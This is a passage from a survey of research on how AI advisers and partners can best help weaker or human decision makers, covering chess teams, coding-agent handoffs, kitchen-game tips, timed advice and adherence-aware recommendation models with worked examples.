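*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) also used simulated teams but changed who decides. Maia, here imitating a player rated 1900, and a Leela network of similar strength each propose a move, and a manager chooses between them if they disagree. Against the teams' opponent, a version of Stockfish, Maia alone scored 0.40 and Leela alone scored 0.35.

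One manager was a much stronger Stockfish, which rated each proposal as if it would play the rest of the game itself. This is pure naive advice. With very little search, the manager raised the team's score to 0.478. Much deeper search raised it to 0.501 at best, although the deepest version would have scored 0.942 playing alone. Almost all of the extra chess skill was wasted because Maia and Leela would make the later moves.

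Another manager learned from the results of the team's own games. It was given only the position, not the proposed moves, and still reached 0.544. An "oracle" that could simulate both team members and the opponent reached 0.799, though part of that must come from knowing exactly how the opponent would play. When Leela was much stronger than Maia, neither the expert nor the trained manager made the team better than Leela alone. The oracle still did, by using Maia's moves sparingly. So a much weaker partner can contribute useful moves, but they are rare and hard to spot.

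In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 club players played Hand and Brain as partners of Maia, a human-like engine, at a rating of 1500. Before every move, they could choose whether to be the hand or the brain. Maia had no training for the partnership, so the study does not test skill-compatible agents.

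It does show the kind of human behaviour such an agent would face. Some players modelled their partner much as a good brain should. One played the brain to limit "the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in", and another called the role "double thinking" because it meant predicting what the AI would do with the piece. Players also revised their view of the engine during the game, and one became convinced that it was playing badly on purpose. A skill-compatible engine avoids some of the best moves to help its partner. A human who noticed this without knowing the reason might trust the engine less and start playing differently, whereas Maia as a partner never changes its play in this way.

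### Handing over unfinished work

A version of the tag-team problem arises when a cheaper language model takes over in the middle of a task. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied this with coding agents, programs that use a language model to repair software over dozens of steps. They tested the agents on 500 real software problems, switching models at various points in the first half of a typical run.

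In a pair of Claude models, the weak model alone solved 54.6% of the problems and the strong one 75.8%. When the strong model started and the weak one finished, they solved 65.6%, keeping about half of the strong model's advantage. When the weak model received the edited files but no record of the earlier work, they solved 60.9%. A pair of GPT models kept 79% of the advantage with the record and 53% without it.

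A chess player who takes over a game can see nearly everything that matters in the position, but a coding agent that takes over a half-repaired program also needs the record of earlier work, which contains the reasons for the edits. A strong coding agent that may have to hand over at any moment therefore has to leave an explanation its successor can use, as well as sound code. The record is worth passing on only from a strong model to a weak one. In both pairs, a strong model that took over from a weak one did better without the weak model's record.

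The models in that study were commercial products that had not been specially prepared for the switch, much like Leela in Tag Team. Strength alone does not seem to prepare a model for it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, cut off the written reasoning of 12 models at many points and had much weaker models finish from there. The more accurate models tended to be slightly less useful to the weaker ones, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was also among the most accurate, ranked first, so a model can be both strong and easy to take over from. With only 12 models, the negative correlation is weak evidence of a real trade-off.

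Sometimes a weaker partner mostly needs a good start. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gave each of two language models half of a maze map and had them agree on a route by conversation. Pairs of weak models often failed over basics, such as whether the row or the column comes first in a coordinate. Having a stronger model write one side's opening messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap. The strong model o3, for example, began by proposing a notation and asking for the missing squares, which gave the weaker model a convention to follow.

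### A partner who responds to the helper

In the chess experiments, the weak partner's policy stays the same whatever the strong agent does. Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-View Decision Processes*, drop that assumption in what they call the *helper-AI problem*. A helper and a person share control and want the same rewards, but the person has mistaken beliefs about what actions lead to. The helper announces a policy $\pi_1$ and commits to it. The person responds with the policy $\pi_2$ that looks best according to their own beliefs, and the helper has to plan for that response:

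$$\max_{\pi_1}\; u_1\big(\pi_1, \pi_2^B(\pi_1)\big), \qquad \pi_2^B(\pi_1) = \arg\max_{\pi_2} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2)$$

Here $u_1$ is the expected total reward under the true probabilities and $u_2$ is the same quantity under the person's. A naive helper plans as if the two were equal. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that its loss is small if the person's beliefs are nearly right. The guarantee is loose. With the discount factor of 0.95 used in their experiments, it gives no useful limit on the loss once the total difference in probabilities for some action reaches 0.025. In one experiment, a simulated driver overestimates the risk of accidents in the fast lanes and can override the car, but each override carries a penalty. A helper that allowed for this did considerably better than the naive one. When the penalty was small, the naive helper did even worse than a car that simply adopted the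 driver's mistaken beliefs, because the driver kept accepting the penalty to take over and drive in the slow lane. The helper was given the driver's exact beliefs from the start, which a real car would not have.

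## Short tips for managers of a virtual kitchen

Someone who reads a written tip has to carry it out alone, whereas an assistant that shares the controls can step in again when its partner goes wrong. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the single sentence of advice that would most improve people's play in a kitchen-management game. Such advice can also help at work. Experienced doctors, for example, learn to order laboratory tests early in a patient's visit, a rule that is easy to state but slow to learn without being told. An algorithm might find similar rules in the detailed records that many employers keep of their workers' decisions.

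### Four burgers

The player has to serve four burgers in as few time steps as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the player assigns every task to a virtual worker. The chef takes 4 steps to cook a burger and 6 to plate one, the sous-chef takes 8 and 2, and the server takes 12 and 1. Players learn these times only by trying out assignments. If the server is free and the only waiting task is cooking, the player can either have the server cook slowly or leave the server idle until a burger is ready for plating. Nothing in the game is random, so the hard part is planning ahead.

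With all three workers, the best possible time is 20 steps, and the server should never cook. In a harder version without the chef, the best possible time is 34 steps, and the server has to cook two of the four burgers to reach it.

A tip is one if-then rule laid over the player's own policy: if condition $\psi(s)$ holds, take action $a$, and otherwise do as usual. A player who follows tip $\rho$ exactly has the policy

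$$\pi_\rho(s) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \psi(s) \text{ holds} \\ \pi_H(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A tip is like an override in every state where its condition holds, except that the player has to carry it out. Rules about particular burgers were too complicated for players, so Bastani and colleagues merged them into short sentences such as "server should cook twice". They also tried combinations of tips in pilot studies, but players could not apply them.

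### Scoring a tip on games already played

Testing every candidate tip on people to find the best one would be too expensive. Records of earlier games are easy to get, but they only show what people do without a tip. Bastani and colleagues use the *performance-difference lemma* to estimate from these records how much a tip would help. This is the same identity that gave the total gain from several overrides in chess.

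As before, $J(\pi)$ is the expected total for a whole game under policy $\pi$. Each time step costs 1 point, so a higher $J$ means a faster kitchen. By the lemma, the shortfall of any policy is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and the average is over games played with $\pi$. Each term in the sum is the cost of one action, meaning how much worse it is than the best action if play is optimal from then on. The costs add up to the whole shortfall because $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ equals the reward for the step plus the expected value of the next state. That value cancels against the $V^*$ at the start of the next term. After all the cancelling, only the optimal value of the starting state and the rewards the player earned remain.

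Applying the lemma to $\pi_H$ and to $\pi_\rho$, and subtracting, gives the exact benefit of a tip:

$$J(\pi_\rho) - J(\pi_H) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}\Big[\sum_t V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\rho}\Big[\sum_t V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The last average is over games that nobody has played yet. Bastani and colleagues therefore assume that the tip barely changes which states players visit, and use the recorded states in both averages. The $V^*$ terms then cancel, which leaves

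$$J(\pi_\rho) - J(\pi_H) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}\Big[\sum_{t:\,\psi(s_t)} Q^*(s_t,a) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

For each tip, the algorithm finds every step in the recorded games where the tip would have applied and adds up how much better the tip's action is than what the player did. It picks the tip with the highest total. To estimate $Q^*$, Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network to play the game well and fitted another model to the results of its play. They scored the tips on the slowest quarter of players, but scoring them on all players selected the same tips.

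### Mistakes that the score omits

The lemma is exact however badly a person plays, because a later mistake counts as a later loss. The approximation introduces the assumption of optimal continuation by using the recorded states in place of the states that tipped players will reach. If a tip leads people into situations where they make more mistakes, the score omits the extra mistakes.

This can make a harmful tip look helpful. In the two-move example, persuading the player to choose A lowered their expected result by 0.1. The tip "play A" would still score +0.15, because $Q^*$ is 1 for A and averages 0.85 over the player's usual even mix of A and B. A player who follows the tip always reaches the position that needs the follow-up, instead of half the time, and loses 0.5 on average there. The score leaves out the resulting extra loss of 0.25.

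The method models where people err, but not how they continue after following the tip. Narayanan and colleagues make this objection in their chess study, where they rank moves by $Q^H$ instead. Bastani and colleagues had already responded to it in their preprint, *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, 2021), where they reported that they had not seen the visited states shift substantially in practice. They give no figures for this, and it fits poorly with the published version, where they write that players who apply a tip move into unfamiliar states and must learn to act well there.

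One of their filters pushes the tips further towards optimal play by discarding any tip that contradicts the expert policy in more than half of the situations where it applies. Such tips could confuse people or make them lose trust. In the two-move example, this filter would discard "play B", even though it is the better advice for that player.

Still, $Q^*$ is easier to estimate, because a program can play the kitchen game as often as necessary, whereas estimating $Q^H$ requires records of people playing. Bastani and colleagues had fewer than 200 recorded players for each version of the game, far less data than the chess clone learned from.

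### Six tips and two kitchens

In the main experiment, 1,317 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played three rounds with a full kitchen. Another 1,011 played two rounds with a full kitchen and then four without the chef. Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions, three of which included a tip.

| Source of the tip | Full kitchen | Kitchen without the chef |
|---|---|---|
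| Scoring by $Q^*$ | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Vote by earlier players | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Imitation of optimal play | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

Earlier participants picked the players' tip most often from a list of 13 or 14. The imitation tip came from the same scoring procedure, but with $Q^*$ replaced by a count of how often the optimal policy takes an action in a given state. The optimal policy can take an action often even if that action makes little difference to the result.

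In the full kitchen, people with the scored tip finished the last round in 22.5 steps on average, against an optimum of 20. (A table in the preprint gives 22.99, compared with 23.86 for people with no tip.) Of the people with the scored tip, 35% played a perfect last round, compared with 24% to 29% in the other conditions. The contrast was starker in the kitchen without the chef, where people with the scored tip averaged 37.1 steps against an optimum of 34, and 19% of them reached the optimum, compared with less than 1% in every other condition.

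The average gain in the harder kitchen is only about 0.7 steps, and the players who reached the optimum can account for all of it. If 19% finished in 34 steps, the other 81% must have averaged about 37.9, roughly the same as people with no tip. This suggests that the tip helped a lot if people could work out the rest of the plan, and little otherwise. It doesn't prove that the tip was useless to everyone else, because the successful players were probably better than average to begin with.

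The scoring formula overestimated how much a tip would help. For players in general, it predicted savings of 2.1 steps in the full kitchen and 1.8 without the chef, but the measured savings were about 0.9 and 0.7. Some of the gap must come from people who ignored the tip, since the formula assumes everyone follows it. The rest could come from later mistakes, though the experiment does not separate the two causes.

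*Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, by the same researchers, lists 1,965 people who started the harder version, of whom 1,011 remained in the data. Bastani and colleagues excluded anyone who needed more than 45 steps in any round, failed attention checks or broke other rules. They ran all conditions at the same time, which keeps the groups comparable at the start. But if a confusing tip pushed more people past the step limit, excluding them would make that tip look better than it was.

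### How a correct tip did harm

The preprint gives the average number of steps in each round without the chef:

| Round without the chef | No tip | Scored tip | Players' tip | Imitation tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.73 | 38.19 | 38.26 | 38.74 |
| 2 | 38.21 | 37.77 | 37.85 | 38.38 |
| 3 | 38.17 | 37.25 | 37.62 | 38.42 |
| 4 | 37.82 | 37.14 | 37.62 | 38.37 |

The imitation tip made no difference in the first round. By the fourth, people given the tip were half a step slower than people with no tip, because they had improved much less.

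Yet the advice was correct, since the sous-chef does plate twice in the optimal plan. Bastani and colleagues point out that plating comes late in the game, when players can no longer change much, and that cooking is the real bottleneck. If the server cooks two burgers, the sous-chef has time to plate. A player who keeps the server away from the stove and still makes the sous-chef plate twice is following one part of the plan without the part that makes it work. The two-move example showed the same danger of naive advice, and here it was observed in real players.

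Timing alone does not explain which tips worked. In the full kitchen, the imitation tip was about chopping, which comes first, but it did not help because it did not keep the chef away from the slow work of plating.

The players' tip was wrong, because the optimal plan has the server cook twice. But in the first round it helped nearly as much as the scored tip, so the two would have been about equally useful to someone working a single shift without the chef. The scored tip became more useful only with practice, so the best advice depended on how long the person would keep playing.

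### Following the tip, and going beyond it

Compliance with the scored tip started low and more than doubled over the four rounds. Players had just learned in the full kitchen never to let the server cook. When Bastani and colleagues asked players who had seen only the full kitchen to imagine the chef's absence, the most popular advice was still that the server shouldn't cook. Compliance with the players' tip was higher throughout, but people given no tip acted in line with it at a similar rate, so it mostly recommended what players would have done anyway.

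Some players' comments in the preprint suggest that they tested the advice before accepting it. One player found it counterintuitive and ignored it at first, but tried it after having trouble and "came out ahead". Another called it a bad tip and wrote, "I couldn't figure out how to incorporate it successfully."

Bastani and colleagues tested payments for following the tip with another 1,496 participants, offering them in the first two rounds without the chef and then stopping. Compliance in the last round was 18% higher than with the tip alone, but players finished only 0.4 steps sooner. Payment combined with a message that successful players had followed the tip raised compliance by 13% and saved 0.01 steps. The small savings in steps suggest that refusal was not the main obstacle. Getting people to take the recommended action is not enough if they don't know what to do before and after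 it, so models of partial compliance, the subject of the next section, cannot solve the problem alone.

Players who benefited from the scored tip also made changes it did not call for. Over the rounds, they increasingly had the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once. Both rules are part of the optimal plan, but nobody had shown this group either one. People with the imitation tip, by contrast, did not discover that the server should cook twice.

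Some of this extra compliance may have required no insight, because once the server is busy cooking, the sous-chef is more often the only worker free to plate. But that explains the improvement from round to round less well. Every round without the chef was identical, so a player with a fixed policy would have kept getting the same average result.

This learning complicates the objection to $Q^*$. A $Q^H$ estimated from the recorded games would have assumed that tipped players continue like people who had never seen the tip. $Q^*$ better described how the 19% who learned the whole plan would continue, but $Q^H$ may have been more accurate for many others. Bastani and colleagues did not test a tip chosen using $Q^H$, so we can't tell from the experiment whether $Q^H$ or $Q^*$ finds better tips. They concede that a more intuitive but less effective strategy could be better advice if the optimal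 plan is too complex for people to work out even with a tip.

The tip also stayed on the screen until the end. Players learned rules that it did not contain, but the experiment could not show whether they would have kept using the tip itself if it had disappeared.

### Advice at selected moments

Bastani and colleagues chose their tips to improve performance, and the learning was a welcome by-product. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, found something similar when participants estimated how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to violate the terms of release before trial. An estimate for one defendant does not affect the next case, but the same person makes both estimates and may learn from advice or start ignoring it.

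The participant first made an estimate alone. A program then decided whether to show them a risk-assessment algorithm's estimate, and if it did, they could revise their own. Noti and Chen had trained this program on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment to recognise when the algorithm would be closer to the truth than the person. They compared it with four alternatives, using 1,096 participants and 54,800 estimates. One alternative used the real outcomes to decide perfectly when to show the advice, which no actual system could do.

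| When advice appeared | Final score | First estimate at least as accurate as the algorithm's | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.5% | – |
| Always | 0.770 | 58.0% | 30.5% |
| At random | 0.755 | 56.8% | 68.3% |
| When the program predicted a benefit | 0.781 | 62.5% | 73.5% |
| With perfect timing | 0.825 | 60.6% | 72.3% |

The score is 1 minus the squared error, averaged over cases, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Choosing when to advise scored only 0.011 higher than advising constantly. The program chose correctly whether to advise in 74.1% of cases, and the result with perfect timing shows how much better timing could still raise the score.

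People accepted advice far more often when it was occasional. Most of this effect seems to come from the advice being rare, because people accepted 68.3% of it even when it came at random moments.

People made their first estimates before seeing any advice on that case, so better first estimates are evidence of learning. The group with the trained program made the best ones. Constant advice did not prevent learning here either, since the group that received it made better first estimates than the group with no advice.

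People may have learned something fairly simple, though, such as to guess lower. Only 29.8% of the defendants in the data violated their terms, so a person can improve just by doing that. The final estimates in the group with the trained program fit this explanation, with a false alarm rate of 22.9%, compared with 52.6% without advice. But they also missed 51.4% of the actual violations, compared with 36.3% without advice.

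### Making learning the goal

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) made learning part of the reward. They were concerned that people who receive ready-made answers may not develop the skill to do without them. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes the risk as a cycle in which people rely too much on AI, learn less about the subject and then rely on AI more. Its 2026 announcement also reports that the research has appeared in *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction*.

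Participants chose which of two exercise plans suited a fictional person with particular goals and health problems. For each question, the assistant could offer no help, an explanation without an answer, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation on request. The reward for a choice of help was

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,p + \lambda\,d$$

where $p$ is 1 if the person answers the current question correctly, $d$ is 1 if they later answer a test question on the same concept correctly without help, and both are otherwise 0. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 rewards only immediate accuracy, and setting it to 1 rewards only learning.

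In this MDP, the assistant is the decision maker and the participant is part of the environment. Its $Q^*$ therefore assumes that the assistant will choose its later help well, but not that the person will answer well. The model's estimates of how people respond come from the records of 142 participants who received the different kinds of help at random. This avoids the gap in the kitchen method, but the model represents the person very coarsely. It has only 64 states, built from the concept in question, the person's past accuracy, their liking for mental effort and whether the AI's recommendation is correct.

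No real assistant would know that last item. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. It matters a great deal for accuracy, because the policy trained for accuracy often withheld help when the AI was wrong.

With that advantage, the accuracy policy led to more correct answers in both experiments (316 and 964 participants) than a fixed policy of always showing a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, people who liked mental effort less answered 77% of the questions correctly with the accuracy policy, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

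Learning was much harder to improve. In the smaller experiment, people who liked mental effort less learned more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy, while people who enjoyed it learned about as much under either. The larger experiment found no reliable difference in learning between the policies for either group. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that they left too little time for practice, because they had replaced some of the assisted questions with test questions. The explanations also taught facts about exercise, but not how to weigh one need against another.

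Learning may have been easier in the kitchen because players repeated the same round and could see at once whether they had become faster. In the exercise task, every question described a different person, and participants received feedback only at the end.

Neither experiment showed the feared loss of skill. People who always received recommendations did not learn detectably less than people under the learning policy. But no group worked entirely without help, and the median session in the larger experiment lasted 14 minutes, so the studies provide little evidence about what happens to a doctor or a judge after years of advice.

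One comparison in the larger experiment suggests a conflict between the two goals. Among people who like mental effort less, those who received only explanations learned more than those who also received recommendations. But they also gave more wrong answers when the AI was mistaken, because a true but irrelevant fact about an exercise could still lead them to the worse plan. Both differences were only just significant ($p = 0.04$).

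## Recommendations that people follow only some of the time

When Bastani and colleagues scored their kitchen tips, they assumed that every player would follow them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead use their *adherence-aware MDP* to find the recommendations that lead to the best results when people follow only some of them.

### A mixture of two policies

At every step, the person follows the recommendation with probability $\theta$, the *adherence level*. Otherwise they fall back on a *baseline policy*, which is what they would have done without advice, or $\pi_H$ in the notation used so far. If the adviser's recommendations come from a policy $\pi_R$, the person's actual policy is

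$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \theta\,\pi_R(a \mid s) + (1-\theta)\,\pi_H(a \mid s)$$

This is the override formula from chess with the gating function fixed at $\theta$, but here the person decides when to follow the advice.

The adviser should plan for a future in which the person again follows some recommendations and refuses others. Let $V_\theta$ be the value of a state under the best possible recommendations, and let

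$$Q_\theta(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_\theta(s')$$

The Bellman equation then becomes

$$V_\theta(s) = \theta \max_a Q_\theta(s,a) + (1-\theta) \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s)\,Q_\theta(s,a)$$

and the best recommendation is the action with the highest $Q_\theta$. At $\theta = 1$ this is $Q^*$, so the best recommendation is naive advice. As $\theta$ approaches 0, the person will make almost all later decisions alone, $Q_\theta$ approaches $Q^H$, and the best recommendation is the one Valuemax would choose. At $\theta = 0.5$ the equation is the one for Stochastic Tag Team. A single number therefore covers the whole range from the person's own continuation to an optimal one.

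Grand-Clément and Pauphilet remark that the baseline itself is the best recommendation when adherence is low enough, which is true in their main example but not in general. For the two-move player with $p = 0.5$, recommending B is better than recommending the even mix of A and B that the player already uses, however rarely the player follows the advice.

Ordinary software can solve the new problem, because it is an ordinary MDP in which the actions are recommendations. The chance of reaching state $s'$ after recommending $a$ is

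$$P_\theta(s' \mid s,a) = \theta\,P(s' \mid s,a) + (1-\theta)\sum_{a'} \pi_H(a' \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a')$$

and the rewards mix in the same way. The person's refusals become part of the chances of moving between states.

The best recommendations never leave the person worse off than the baseline, because the adviser could always recommend the baseline. Higher adherence also never lowers the best achievable result, because the adviser can reproduce the old behaviour by sometimes recommending what the person would have done anyway. Both guarantees require advice that takes $\theta$ into account.

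### Five states

The main example shows what can happen to naive advice. The person starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 or 3, then to state 4 or 5, where they stay permanently. State 2 gives a reward of 0.1 once, state 4 gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other states give no reward. The discount factor is 0.5.

| State | Baseline | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Go to 3 | Go to 2 |
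| 2 | Go to 5 | Go to 4 |
| 3 | Go to 4 | Go to 5 |

The baseline leads through state 3 to state 4, which is worth 0.5 from the start. Someone who follows every recommendation reaches state 4 through state 2 and also collects the 0.1. That adds 0.05 after discounting, for a total of 0.55.

Someone who follows only some recommendations can end up in the worthless state 5 in two ways. They can follow the first recommendation and refuse the second, or refuse the first and follow the second. They reach state 4 only if they follow both or refuse both, so the expected total is

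$$0.05\,\theta + 0.5\big[\theta^2 + (1-\theta)^2\big] = 0.5 - 0.95\,\theta + \theta^2$$

This agrees with the general formula in the paper. The total is lowest at $\theta = 0.475$, where it is about 0.27, and stays below the baseline's 0.5 until $\theta$ reaches 0.95. A mixture of two policies can therefore do much worse than either alone.

More than half of this loss comes from careless advice. The recommendation in state 3 is to go to state 5, which is plainly wrong. It costs nothing under perfect adherence, because the person never visits state 3, so the policy still counts as optimal from the start. But a program that computed the best action in every state would recommend state 4 there. With that correction, only one way of reaching state 5 remains, and the total is

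$$0.5 - 0.45\,\theta + 0.5\,\theta^2$$

The lowest value is now about 0.40, at $\theta = 0.45$. The remaining loss comes from ignoring partial adherence. At the first move, state 3 is worth 1, because the person goes on to state 4 whether or not they follow the next recommendation. State 2 is worth $0.1 + \theta$, because they go on to state 4 only if they follow it. The adviser should therefore recommend state 2 only if $\theta$ exceeds 0.9, the threshold that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also derive. Even someone who follows 85% of recommendations is better off going through state 3, which is the worse route under optimal play.

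### How much naive advice can cost

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount $M$, there is an MDP in which naive advice leaves the person at least $M$ worse off than no advice. The proof uses the same five states and moves the discount factor towards 1, so that a person stuck in state 5 loses more and more future reward.

Their proof relies on the careless recommendation, but the result doesn't depend on it. With the corrected advice, the change from the baseline is

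$$0.1\,\gamma\,\theta - \theta(1-\theta)\,\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}$$

and the second term still grows without limit. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\theta = 0.9$, the baseline earns 98.0 and naive advice 89.3, all for the sake of an extra 0.1.

The loss has no upper limit in absolute terms, but the total at stake grows too. In this example, the loss from the corrected advice never exceeds a quarter of the baseline's total. The share can be larger for plans that need more steps. If the recommended route required ten correct steps in a row, a person with $\theta = 0.9$ who would get every step wrong without advice would lose about 59% of the baseline's total.

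Partial adherence can also help. Suppose state 5 gives a reward of 2 per step and both policies stay as they are in the table. The expected total is then $0.5 + 1.05\,\theta - \theta^2$, which peaks at about 0.78, well above the 0.5 and 0.55 that the two policies earn separately. The baseline takes the right action in state 2 and the recommended policy takes the right action in state 3, but neither policy alone reaches the state where it acts correctly. Partial adherence can help here only because the recommended policy is suboptimal. A policy chosen to reach state 5 through state 2 would earn 1.05, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that a mixture can never beat a policy that is optimal for the true problem.

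### Refusing step by step or once and for all

The model assumes that following one recommendation does not make the person more likely to follow the next. It needs only the average adherence at each step, not the reasons people refuse.

People might instead decide at the start whether to trust the adviser and stick to that decision. They then follow either the adviser's policy or their own throughout, so naive advice is best whatever $\theta$ is. With $\theta = 0.5$ in the five-state example, such people average 0.525 under naive advice, while people who decide afresh at every step average 0.40, even with the corrected advice. Both groups follow half of all recommendations, but the adviser should send the first group to state 2 and the second to state 3. A designer therefore needs to know whether refusals come in runs as well as how common they are.

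Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also consider refusals that come at the worst possible moments. The person must follow each recommendation with a probability of at least $\theta$, but an imaginary opponent may raise that probability wherever doing so does the most harm. The best recommendations are the same as before. Following them is never worse than reverting to the baseline, so the opponent gains nothing by raising the probability above $\theta$. If a designer knows only that adherence lies between 0.6 and 0.9, planning for 0.6 therefore gives the best guarantee.

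Naive advice lacks this protection, and following it more often can lead to worse results. In the five-state example, someone who follows 30% of the corrected recommendations earns 0.41. Someone who always follows the first recommendation but follows the second only 30% of the time earns 0.20.

### Simulated machines and patients

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet simulated two standard problems to see how much adherence matters in less artificial settings. In the first, an operator decides when to repair a machine that wears out over time. In the second, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient whose health may decline. Higher doses lower the risk of death but carry a penalty. The table compares naive advice with the best advice for the same adherence level, and each loss shown is the largest across all adherence levels.

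| Baseline policy | Largest loss from naive advice | Naive advice is best from |
|---|---|---|
| Never repair the machine | 13.34% | $\theta = 0.88$ |
| Repair it only after a breakdown | 4.01% | – |
| Always give a low dose | 6.52% | $\theta = 0.82$ |
| Always give a medium dose | 0.97% | $\theta = 0.51$ |
| Always give a high dose | almost 0% | $\theta = 0.20$ |

(For the second baseline, the loss is at most about 0.5% when adherence is 0.35 or higher.)

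The action a person takes when they refuse a recommendation matters as much as how often they refuse. The naive plan gives low doses to fairly healthy patients and high doses to sicker ones. If the doctor usually gives high doses, a refusal reduces the reward somewhat but leaves the patient safe. If the doctor usually gives low doses, a patient whose health declines may not get the high dose that the plan relies on.

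These losses are moderate compared with the unlimited ones in the theorem. The simulations are also favourable to the method, because the simulated people behave exactly as the model assumes and the adviser has the correct $\theta$ and baseline. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a World Health Organization figure for long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness that is as low as 50%. At that level, naive advice would be the best choice in the dose problem only if the baseline were the high dose.

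### Silence, and adherence that varies

Using a single $\theta$ for every state and action is a strong simplification. In the five-state example, the choice between the two routes depends entirely on adherence in state 2. Someone who follows only 80% of recommendations in state 2 should avoid that state, even if they follow 95% overall.

Adherence can also depend on which action the adviser recommends. Suppose one action is worth 10 but people accept it 30% of the time, another is worth 8 and people accept it 90% of the time, and people who decline take a baseline action worth 5. Recommending the first action yields 6.5 on average, while recommending the second yields 7.7. Adherence therefore changes which recommendation is best, even in a single decision. A constant $\theta$ could not do this in a single decision, because it would scale the benefit of every recommendation equally.

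*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, by Chen, Li and colleagues, lets adherence vary with both the state and the recommended action, and adds an option to *defer*, meaning to say nothing. If the adviser defers, the person follows $\pi_H$. If it recommends action $m$, the person's choice has the distribution

$$\Pr(a \mid s,m) = \begin{cases} \theta(s,m) & \text{if } a = m \\[4pt] \big(1-\theta(s,m)\big)\,\dfrac{\pi_H(a \mid s)}{1-\pi_H(m \mid s)} & \text{if } a \neq m \end{cases}$$

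Adherence has a slightly different meaning here. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, a person who ignores the advice may still happen to take the recommended action. If they would take it 60% of the time anyway, an adherence level of 0.5 raises that to 80%. In the model with deferral, $\theta(s,m)$ is the total probability of taking the recommended action, so a value of 0.5 would mean that the advice lowered this probability from 60% to 50%. The proof that higher adherence always helps rules out such cases by assuming that recommending an action never makes it less likely. An adherence level estimated for one model would therefore be wrong in the other.

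Each recommendation carries a penalty $\beta$, because otherwise the adviser would have no reason to defer. The best adviser speaks only where its advice, now and later, could gain at least $\beta$ over staying silent for the rest of the game. A designer can instead limit the expected number of recommendations per game and derive a suitable $\beta$ from that limit. This is similar to the intervention budget in chess, but the calculation includes the effect of later advice, which Narayanan and colleagues left out. The calculation can be exact because the test game has only 140 states.

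That game is a version of Flappy Bird in which a bird crosses a grid, collecting stars and avoiding walls. One simulated player chases the stars in the next column and another avoids the walls in it. Both follow advice to climb steeply 70% of the time and all other advice 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.3 stars per recommendation, the adviser mostly left the star-chaser alone where there were few walls and the cautious player alone where there were many, so it advised each player mainly where that player was weak. No people took part, so the experiment shows only that the method works when its model of adherence is correct.

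### Measuring adherence

In practice, the adviser has to learn how often people follow its recommendations. When that is the only unknown, the adviser in Chen, Li and colleagues' method starts by assuming that the person will follow every recommendation. It plans on that basis, records what the person does, and lowers its estimates of adherence as refusals accumulate, while keeping them at the high end of the range consistent with the data. In the bird game, this method lost less reward while learning than a leading general-purpose algorithm did.

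The approach disadvantages its first users, because an adviser that assumes perfect adherence gives them naive advice until it learns that people don't always comply. In the five-state example, the adviser would keep sending people to state 2 until its estimate of adherence there fell below 0.9.

The mathematical guarantee is also weak for a human audience. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it limits the number of games with clearly inferior advice to

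$$\frac{H^2 S^2 A}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a game, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $\epsilon$ the shortfall that counts as acceptable. General-purpose methods of the same type need a further factor of $H$. For 20 steps, 140 states, 3 actions and an acceptable shortfall of one star, the formula gives about 24 million games. If the adviser must also learn the rules of the game and the person's habits, the corresponding figure is more than a billion. These are worst cases, and learning can be much faster, but no individual could supply anything like that much data.

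*A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos, 2023) estimates a single adherence level, which needs far less data. The program keeps a running count of how often the person takes the recommended action while learning the value of recommendations. It requires a known baseline that always chooses the same action in the same state, because otherwise it could not distinguish refusal from compliance.

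Even then, the count is ambiguous whenever the recommendation and the baseline agree, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out. Suppose a doctor would have chosen the recommended treatment anyway in 70% of cases and accepts the advice in half of the others. The records show 85% agreement, but the adherence level is 50%. In the dose problem with a low-dose baseline, a designer who used 85% would wrongly conclude that naive advice was best. Designers should count only the cases in which the advice and the baseline differ, although these may be few.

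### Overrides at work

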